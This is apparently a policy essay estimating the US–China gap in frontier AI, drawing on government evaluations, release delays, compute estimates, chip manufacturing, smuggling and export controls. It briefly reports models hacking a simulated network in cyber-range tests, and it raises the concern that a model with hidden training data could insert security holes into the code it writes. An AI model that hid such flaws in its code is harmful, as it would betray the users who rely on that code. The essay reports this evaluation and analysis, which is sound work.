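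American models have since improved. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no planned route for the attacker, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best American models when K3 came out, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, including the absence of human defenders and a set-up mistake that gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Even so, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is large, and a lag measured against the American models of July is out of date.

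### Can an American agency test Chinese models fairly?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its brief goes beyond measuring ability. Some of its most important evidence comes from a test that outsiders cannot inspect. In its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI warned that the company's models lagged in performance, cost and security, and that their censorship was a possible risk to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later used the Kimi K3 results to declare American dominance in AI. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the agency would have published the opposite result as eagerly.

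CAISI's methods do not appear to put Chinese models at a disadvantage on SWE-bench. Its score for V4 is about 7 points below the 80.6 percent that DeepSeek reported, and its score for GPT-5.5 is nearly 8 points below the 88.7 percent that IBTimes Australia gives. CAISI says its results on this test tend to be lower than other people's because of differences in instructions, tools and limits on computing.

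CAISI took extra steps to help GLM-5.2 score well. It used Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics problems, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. It also reproduced two of the company's reported results. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

The complaint about secret questions is weaker than it first seems. Only two benchmarks in the V4 evaluation, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held out, and a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, controls ARC-AGI-2. V4 was furthest behind on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is also public. Since the weights of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 are available, a Chinese university with enough chips could run these tests itself and publish the results.

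The choice of fields is more open to criticism. Committing to a list in advance stops an evaluator from dropping tests whose results it dislikes, but not from choosing fields in which the other side is known to be weak. CAISI knew from its work on Kimi K2 Thinking that Chinese models struggled with hacking, and hacking then made up a fifth of V4's score. A security agency has good reasons to test hacking, and all five fields are reasonable to include. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag depends on how it weighted them, and a different, equally defensible set of weights would have given a different lag.

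Evaluators outside the US government also find that Chinese models are behind, though usually by somewhat less. The closest independent check is AISI's estimate of four to seven months, although Britain is an American ally and AISI works with CAISI. Epoch used different tests and found an average lag of seven months. If the lag CAISI found were mainly due to bias, two groups using different methods would be unlikely to arrive at similar figures.

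Reports from Asia sometimes give a much more favourable picture of China, but their best-known figures, such as the 3 percent gap in China Daily, don't come from rival tests by Asian governments. In South Korea, Park's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) reported in October that DeepSeek had come second in the world in a cybersecurity ranking from Artificial Analysis. This is hard to reconcile with what CAISI and AISI found about DeepSeek's V4 in the spring and summer. DeepSeek had released newer models by then, which may explain part of the difference. Safety filters may also matter. CAISI switches off the filters on American companies' models to measure their full capabilities. If Artificial Analysis tested the versions that ordinary customers get, American models would have lost points whenever a filter blocked them.

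Fair testing with private questions depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models' weights. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights when the two institutes examined it, and the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. To test one of Alibaba's closed models on PortBench, CAISI would have to send its private questions to servers that Alibaba controls, and the questions might not stay private.

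## What can outsiders not see, in China and in the United States?

Evaluators can only compare models they can access. Five years ago, this was mainly a problem with Chinese models. Today it is probably a bigger problem in the United States, where companies publish little about their best models and sometimes use them for months before anyone else can.

### From Wu Dao to open weights, and partly back

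On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, breaking the record of 1.6 trillion set by a Google model, according to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the work, called it the largest language model in the world. But outsiders couldn't test it, and they'd had no better access to the first Wu Dao, a few months older. Hecate He reported on the technology site Synced that the team was planning an interface for companies and individuals, and a reader asked in the comments where the "open source" was.

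Analysts had no models to test, so they relied on size, which is a poor guide to performance. GovAI used parameter counts as a rough proxy because performance usually improves with scale, and judged partly on this basis that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. The Beijing academy also built BaGuaLu, which had 14.5 trillion parameters, 83 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the two counts can't be compared directly because BaGuaLu was a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3. More recently, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched DeepSeek's R1 on the Epoch index with about a fifth of the parameters.

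Open weights ended most of this guesswork. DeepSeek published its models with detailed technical reports, and Alibaba's Qwen models were already widely used. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some flagship models. By 2025, American researchers could learn more about the best Chinese models than about the best American ones.

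Some developers then began keeping their models closed. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba was offering Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own cloud service and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. Tencent's main models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 were closed too. The newsletter attributes the change to financial pressure. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese state had praised open source without paying for it. Taipei Times (2026) adds that Zhipu and MiniMax now have shareholders to satisfy, and that charging for closed models is a way out of a price war. It also notes that ByteDance has always kept its models closed, so open weights never gave a complete picture of Chinese AI.

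The retreat from open weights has been partial, since DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all published the weights of new flagship models after ChinaTalk's report. Outsiders can also still test closed models. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, for example, appears on Arena's rankings because anyone can send it questions. But evaluators can't see a closed model's parameter count or run private tests on their own computers.

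### What the weights leave out

A downloaded model shows its own design and size, but not how much computing went into it. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for pre-training at six operations per active parameter per token of text. For DeepSeek's V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Anyone can check the figure of 37 billion active parameters by examining the model. The figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens comes from DeepSeek's report, and outsiders can't confirm it from the weights. The rule that estimates training compute from these two figures also leaves out trial runs and post-training, which takes a growing share of the total.

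Weights don't show which chips a developer used, either. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, but the model would look the same if the company had used smuggled chips or rented better ones abroad.

Training data are also hidden. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argues that without the data nobody can rule out that a model would insert security holes into the code it writes. This secrecy also makes benchmark scores harder to trust. Evaluators cannot search the data for leaked test questions or for text that an American model wrote, so they have to infer the presence of either from the model's behaviour. This is why CAISI could not tell from its results how much contamination had helped DeepSeek.

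Government and military work is the least visible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Beijing has spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting private companies whose AI has practical defence uses. Those companies advertise some of their products, but a general-purpose model built for the army would presumably never appear on a public leaderboard.

### What American companies keep to themselves

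OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how capability depends on computing, data and design. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes this openness as a norm that American companies have since dropped and ought to restore.

Outsiders have to infer the sizes of current American models from hints. scaling01 bases its estimates for Anthropic's Opus and some of OpenAI's GPT models on a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor, who said they were similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. Estimates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to 3 trillion, and Anthropic's Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion. By contrast, anyone with the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can count its 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 thinks K3 is less efficient than its American rivals,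 but outsiders can't check this without reliable figures for the American models.

Anthropic's 200-plus-page *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is detailed about safety tests but vague about training. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The card is more specific about timing. Anthropic gave its staff "the first early version" on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

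Ordinary customers got a model of about the same ability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. scaling01 estimates that the two models are about one point apart on the Epoch index. By that estimate, the public was 105 days behind Anthropic's own employees. The true gap could be smaller, because Anthropic kept training the model and saved several versions along the way, so the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic described in April.

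### Should the American lead be two months longer?

A ChinaTalk essay on what would happen if the United States slowed its AI development argues that Epoch's estimate of China's average lag, seven months, is too short because Epoch dates models by their public release. The author writes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The author adds two months to the American lead and calls this a personal estimate.

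The size of the correction depends on the difference between the two countries' delays:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If American developers typically wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese developers wait one, a seven-month lag between public releases means a nine-month lag between finished models. If both wait three months, the lag is seven months by either measure.

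How long American companies wait to release their models has varied a lot. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. It argues that competition has since pushed companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says that every major model spends months in internal use, citing an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but was still months from release. The two accounts are compatible if staff start using a model while the company is still testing it, as they did with Mythos. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, also says that companies use their best models for months before any outsider, including the government,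 learns of them.

Much less is known about the Chinese delay. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add a month to the gap. Chinese companies also have less money, so leaving a finished model unsold would hurt them more. Both points suggest that delays are shorter in China, but not by how much. An adjustment of two months is reasonable, but so is one month or three.

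Accounting for the best-documented American release delay, that of Mythos, may change the estimated lead over a particular Chinese model very little. Going by release dates alone, American developers reached Kimi K3's level at least 133 days before K3 came out in July, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. If the February version of Mythos was already better than K3, the minimum rises by nine days, to 142. A larger correction would need evidence that OpenAI had held GPT-5.4 Pro or a similar model for a long time before selling it.

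Changes in how long developers wait to release finished models could mislead people about the trend. If Chinese developers release at once and the true lag stays at nine months, then increasing the American delay from two months to five shrinks the public lag from seven months to four, even though China hasn't gained anything. scaling01 suspects that something like this happened in July, when K3 seemed to have almost caught up. In that account, OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because the legal position was unclear. Both models came out in September, but that doesn't show they were ready in July.

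### Could a secret Chinese project be ahead?

Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, and their best internal model is probably better than anything they sell. Being ahead of the United States would be much harder. If China's public models are seven months behind and American companies wait two months before release, a Chinese developer would need an unreleased model nine months ahead of China's best public model just to match what American companies have internally.

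OpenAI had o1 for ten months before releasing it, so a delay that long is possible. But if one of the known Chinese companies held back the world's best model for that long, it would give up most of a year's sales while struggling to raise money, and would meanwhile be releasing much weaker models under its own name. A state project is more plausible because it wouldn't need customers, though it would still need chips, electricity, researchers and suppliers.

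**Chips.** Bengio and colleagues say leading models are pre-trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could find hidden computing power, reports that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would use less than a tenth of those, so the count can't rule one out.

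Better records would narrow the range but not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the two countries, which would let investigators use the records of chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project thinks investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Based on Epoch's total, the 1.5 percent they missed would be about 300,000 chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

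**Electricity and buildings.** According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A hidden site could in principle generate that itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds. Getting rid of the heat is harder to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer would see at smaller sites:

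| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chillers, unusual beside a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single test, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding close to 100,000 would be difficult.

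A secret project could use a data centre that inspectors already know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that unreported chips could sit in its ordinary server rooms. Satellite images show where a data centre is and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not whether it is serving customers or training a model. Of all the ways to hide a training run, this one seems the hardest to detect from outside.

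**Researchers.** A project on this scale would need many of China's best researchers. Their absence would probably leave noticeable gaps at the leading labs, and former colleagues would talk. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to detect such a project. Foreigners also visit these labs. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* describes teams in which many of the core contributors are still students. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, had spoken to most of the Chinese labs when he predicted that nobody would release an open-weight equivalent of Mythos in 2026. Visitors see only what their hosts let them see, so this is modest evidence.

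**Purchases and money.** A few foreign companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. TSMC does most of the specialised packaging, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. These companies would have records of large orders, though smuggled chips might not appear under the real buyer's name and chips made in China might not appear at all. The known spending doesn't suggest a crash programme. AI Frontiers put the cost of a single frontier training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported defence money in the hundreds of millions, spread over many companies. ChinaTalk says the state has put hundreds of billions into chip hardware but has only begun to support AI labs.

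A hidden project small enough to escape notice would also have to beat much larger competitors. With 10,000 H100s running for three months, it would have 21.6 million chip-hours, nearly eight times what DeepSeek reported for V3. That is enough to train a good model, but V3 dates from 2024, and American companies have far more computing for both experiments and final training runs. The project could read everyone else's research without publishing its own. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing, partly because a follower who learns of a new method must still spend perhaps three months on a new training run.

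Theft would avoid most of these costs. AI Frontiers warns that a state could steal an American model before its release, and notes that a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. A stolen model would immediately bring China level with the company it was stolen from, but China would need the chips and researchers to build the next model to stay level.

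A secret project ahead of China's public models is therefore quite possible, but one ahead of American companies' internal models is unlikely. The evidence is weaker than it would be for a secret nuclear test. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded after DeepSeek's rise that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. It also says that the Chinese government shares its companies' goal of building AGI, which contradicts what Chan told Congress. If CSET is right, the state has a motive for a secret project, but it would still have to gather more computing power than the companies it depends on without anyone noticing the resulting shortage.

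### Which way each unknown pushes the estimate

The table takes the public lag of about seven months as its starting point.

| Unknown | Effect on the estimated American lead | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| American models in use inside companies before release | Longer | One to three months, after allowing for shorter Chinese delays |
| Chinese models awaiting release | Shorter | Probably weeks, already allowed for in the row above |
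| Leaked test questions in training data | Longer if Chinese models benefit more, shorter if American ones do | Unclear, since both countries' developers hide their data |
| Closed Chinese models that evaluators can't run themselves | Either way | Growing, because fewer private tests will be possible |
| Size and training compute of American models | No change in the lag; a larger lead in efficiency if the models are smaller than Chinese ones with equal scores | Moderate |
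| Total compute and origin of chips in China | No change today; a shorter lead in future if China has more than outsiders count | Potentially large for forecasts |
| Chinese theft of an unreleased American model | Shorter, possibly to nothing for a time | Large but temporary unless China can build the successor |
| A secret state or military project in China | Shorter, or reversed if it is ahead | Very large if it exists, but unlikely |

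## How large is the gap in computing power, and what lead should it produce?

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that IFP estimated from past trends that this gap should produce a lead of about 13 months. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months since 2023. If both figures are right, Chinese developers are doing much better than expected from their hardware.

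### Three uses for the same chips

Developers need compute to train models, run experiments to learn how to train the next one, and serve customers. Training a single competitive model is the easiest of these to do with limited compute, as DeepSeek showed when it trained V3 on about 2,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic training data and basic research. These figures cover one company in one year, but they illustrate what a sixteenfold gap means. A company with a sixteenth of OpenAI's research computing would have had about $310 million worth, less than OpenAI used for its final runs alone. It could still train a good model, but would have to choose the design after far fewer trials. Some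 Chinese companies are further behind than that. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese companies have felt the shortage most when serving customers. Moonshot admitted in July 2025 that its new Kimi K2 was extremely slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same embarrassment, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for lack of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. The CFR commentary on DeepSeek's V4 argues that the model's low price matters little if DeepSeek can't run it for many people. Mint suggests the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since firms with more chips can then host the models.

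Fewer customers also means less money to buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk.

### How much compute each side has

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, weighting each chip by how many operations it performs per second compared with Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This includes chips that China has bought, smuggled or made itself, and those it can use through foreign cloud services.

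Comparisons with the United States give very different ratios depending on what they compare:

| Source | What it compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | Share of the world's high-end AI compute | 74% | 14% | 5 |
| RAND, May 2025 | Share of total compute | 77% | 12% | 6 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | One large company's share of the world's advanced compute | Google, 15% | DeepSeek, 1% | 15 |
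| IFP, 2026 | Compute available to the top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad | | | 16 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | AI computing power that each country makes | | | 50 |

The Federal Reserve's figures are as cited in Just Security, a law and policy journal, and RAND's are from its *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The ratio of 50 presumably includes chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for American companies.

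A single company trains each model, so national totals are the wrong basis for judging who will build the best one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and that the compute available to one project is what matters. China's companies are smaller and more numerous, so the gap between the two countries' best-equipped labs is wider than the gap between their national totals. By October 2026, several American tech giants each had a larger stock of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

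IFP's ratio is therefore the most relevant, though it is no more certain than the estimates it rests on. IFP also wants Washington to act on the gap, and its paper *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends tighter US controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment.

Counting operations per second also overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at 76 percent of an H100's speed, but it reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. A chip count based on the rated speed would overstate the 910C's contribution by about a quarter.

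### From a ratio to a lead in time

Effective compute means computing power multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Suppose American labs have R times as much effective compute as Chinese labs, and that it grows g times a year in both countries. After T years, Chinese labs will have g^T times what they have today. They reach today's American level when g^T = R, which gives

T = ln R / ln g

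where ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 16 and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, then T = 2.77 / 2.71, or just over one year. With equal growth in both countries, this T is both the lag and the forward-looking gap.

The results depend heavily on g. If the hardware devoted to AI grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, g is 5. If better methods also triple what developers get from each chip every year, g is 15. These growth rates are illustrative. The column for 13 uses the rate implied by IFP's figures of 16 times the compute and a 13-month lead.

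| American advantage in compute | Lead if g = 5 | Lead if g = 13 | Lead if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 7.5 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 29 months | 18 months | 17 months |

At IFP's implied rate, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds only a little over three months to the predicted lead, so a mistake in counting chips changes the prediction only slightly. If ChinaTalk's range for China's total also applied to its top labs, it would move the predicted lead by about two and a half months at most.

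The choice between national and company figures matters more. A ratio of five predicts a lead of 7.5 months, close to what Epoch has measured, so hardware would explain the whole American lead. A ratio of 16 predicts a lead about six months longer than the measured one, and that difference needs another explanation. IFP's conclusion that Chinese labs recover half their disadvantage by distilling American models depends on using the larger ratio. The larger ratio is the better choice, for the reason the AI Futures Project gives, but the size of the unexplained difference remains uncertain because it depends on this choice.

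The formula also assumes that effective compute grows at the same rate in both countries. If American effective compute grew thirteenfold in a year and Chinese effective compute only eightfold, the ratio would rise from 16 to 26 and the lead from 13 months to 15. If Chinese effective compute grew faster, both would shrink.

The quickest way for China to remove most of its nominal disadvantage in computing power would be to pool the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project imagined China putting about 10 percent of the world's compute, out of a national share of 15 percent, into one project. Compared with Google's 15 percent, that would make the ratio 1.5 and the predicted lead less than two months. In practice, the chips are in different data centres, come from different makers and are already being used to serve customers, so a pooled project would get much less from them than the total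 suggests.

### What China can make itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of them. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared these chips with Nvidia's. They found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that by mid-2025 Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as the Ascend 910C.

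Speed is only useful if data arrive in time. A chip's memory bandwidth limits how quickly it can fetch data from its own memory, and the links between chips limit how well thousands of them can work on one model. Blablová and Rahman thought Huawei might draw level on memory bandwidth with the next generation of chips if recent trends continued, though they warned that controls on memory stood in the way. Specifications that Tom's Hardware gives for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200 allow a check:

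| | Ascend 910C and Nvidia B200 | Ascend 950DT and Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.2 and 8 | 4 and 19–22 |
| Nvidia's advantage in memory bandwidth | 2.5 times | about 5 times |
| Speed of Huawei's links between chips | Less than half of Nvidia's | About three quarters of Nvidia's |

Huawei has nearly caught up on links between chips but fallen further behind on memory. Huawei's 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. This gap is much larger than the threefold gap of 2025, but the 2025 comparison used more precise arithmetic, so the two ratios don't show a trend.

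**Manufacturing.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The US and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC uses older equipment. SemiAnalysis says SMIC makes Ascend chips on processes roughly equivalent to 7 and 6 nanometres. These are names for generations of chipmaking, and lower numbers are newer. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) puts SMIC's processes three to five years behind TSMC's and says China's prototypes of the most advanced lithography machines are probably far from reliable.

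Older equipment also produces more defective chips. Fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reportedly work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, so SMIC needs at least 1.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips of a given size. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines reducing this waste by making smaller pieces of silicon and joining them with advanced packaging. If flaws fall at random on a wafer and half the full-size chips work, about 71 percent of half-size pieces will work. This saves silicon but demands more of the packaging and the links between the pieces.

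SMIC can also make more chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 wafers a month. The newsletter AI Central reports a more ambitious plan to double 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Under either projection, SMIC should be able to make enough processors for a large domestic market.

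**Memory.** AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that sit beside them. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. News of the ban leaked months earlier, and Heim says Chinese companies used the time to stockpile enough for the next few years. CEIAS puts CXMT, China's leading memory maker, three to four years behind the world's best. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 use Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Memory therefore limits China's supply of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does, and the limit will tighten as the stockpile runs down unless CXMT improves quickly.

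Slow memory limits performance most when a model writes long answers. This used to be a problem mainly for serving customers, but it now affects training too, because developers spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many long attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

TSMC made some of Huawei's best chips in Taiwan, for a Chinese company that was secretly buying them for Huawei. Heim puts the total at about 3 million pieces of silicon, equivalent in computing power to about a million H100s, while Blablová and Rahman say over 2 million pieces. TSMC has since stopped the shipments, so Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what SMIC can make alone.

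**Software.** Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, came out 12 years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code to CANN. Many Chinese companies use Huawei's Ascend chips to run models for customers and save their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware.

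That may be changing. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN.

Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware and to have a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. China would have to fix its manufacturing, memory and software while foreign companies spent heavily to improve theirs. Sixteen months later, the case for their forecast looks at least as strong, since the memory gap has grown and Chinese memory still goes into only a small share of Huawei's chips.

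### How Chinese companies get American chips

About two-thirds of China's AI computing power will still come from American chips at the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have several ways of getting those chips or ones nearly as good.

**Legal purchases.** Nvidia first sold China slightly weakened chips, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, and later the H20. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Beijing then told its customs officers to block it, AI Central reports, and in April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. In August there were reports that Beijing might let the chips in, but TrendForce still considered shipments highly uncertain (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip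 Autonomy*, 2026). Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are made for gaming and design and are just weak enough to fall outside the export rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. A year earlier, Heim had written that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

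US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but long let those companies rent the same chips abroad. 80,000 Hours considers renting the main way Chinese companies get access to these chips. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

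By late November 2026 the US Department of Commerce had tightened the rules on renting to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found that data centres in the region had spare capacity, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The spare capacity is fairly good evidence that the rules are having an effect, since American customers are short of chips and owners have a strong incentive to rent them out. The Zhipu report is weaker evidence, because it concerns one company and developers delay models for many reasons.

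The tighter rules also came too late to explain why American models pulled ahead on leaderboards in November, because developers had already trained the ranked models. Any effect should show up in Chinese models released in 2027, and it may be modest. If rented chips make up a third of the computing power Chinese labs use and the labs lose all of them, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to 24 times, and the predicted lead would grow by about two months.

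McGuire argued in his CFR commentary that closing every loophole on chips, models and chipmaking tools would give the United States a lead "measured in years, not months". That looks too optimistic based on hardware alone. If Chinese labs lost every American chip, and those chips were two-thirds of their compute, the American compute advantage would be 48-fold and the predicted lead about 18 months. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 170-fold. His forecast could still come true if the advantage kept growing for several years, or if growth in effective compute slowed.

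Many of the people making these arguments have something to gain. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs that export controls hold back, credits the controls with helping to create the American lead in compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips in China, says that the controls have failed and that China is right behind the United States.

### Do export controls speed up China's own chip industry?

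Critics argue that the controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, who then earn the money and experience they need to catch up. Sales figures support the claim that customers are switching. Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 percent. TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end market in 2026.

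Chinese suppliers can have nearly 90 percent of the market while American chips still provide most of China's compute. The market is short of chips, so even a large share of it may not be many chips. TrendForce's figure also covers only high-end chips sold in China in one year, and it presumably leaves out rented chips abroad, smuggled chips and gaming cards.

Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted sales. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, and Chan describes a drive to build nearly every part of the supply chain at home. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing turned it down. Chinese customers would probably have faced pressure to buy Huawei's chips even without American controls, though somewhat later and with less urgency.

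The effect of export controls also depends on which products they cover. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on selling lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers help it less than better machines would. For the next few years, the controls will almost certainly leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have.

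The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. A Chinese industry with guaranteed customers and heavy state support could eventually solve its problems with memory and lithography, and the United States would then lose its lead in hardware and its influence over China's supply. The controls have probably improved the United States' chances of building transformative AI first if it arrives before 2030, but they may have reduced those chances if it takes until the late 2030s.

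### Can efficiency replace hardware?

Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by The Next Web, contrasts American labs that rely on plentiful Nvidia chips with Chinese labs that take a leaner approach. Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that chip controls had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". This is partly right, since DeepSeek's methods for V3 were a real advance and important ideas often need very little compute.

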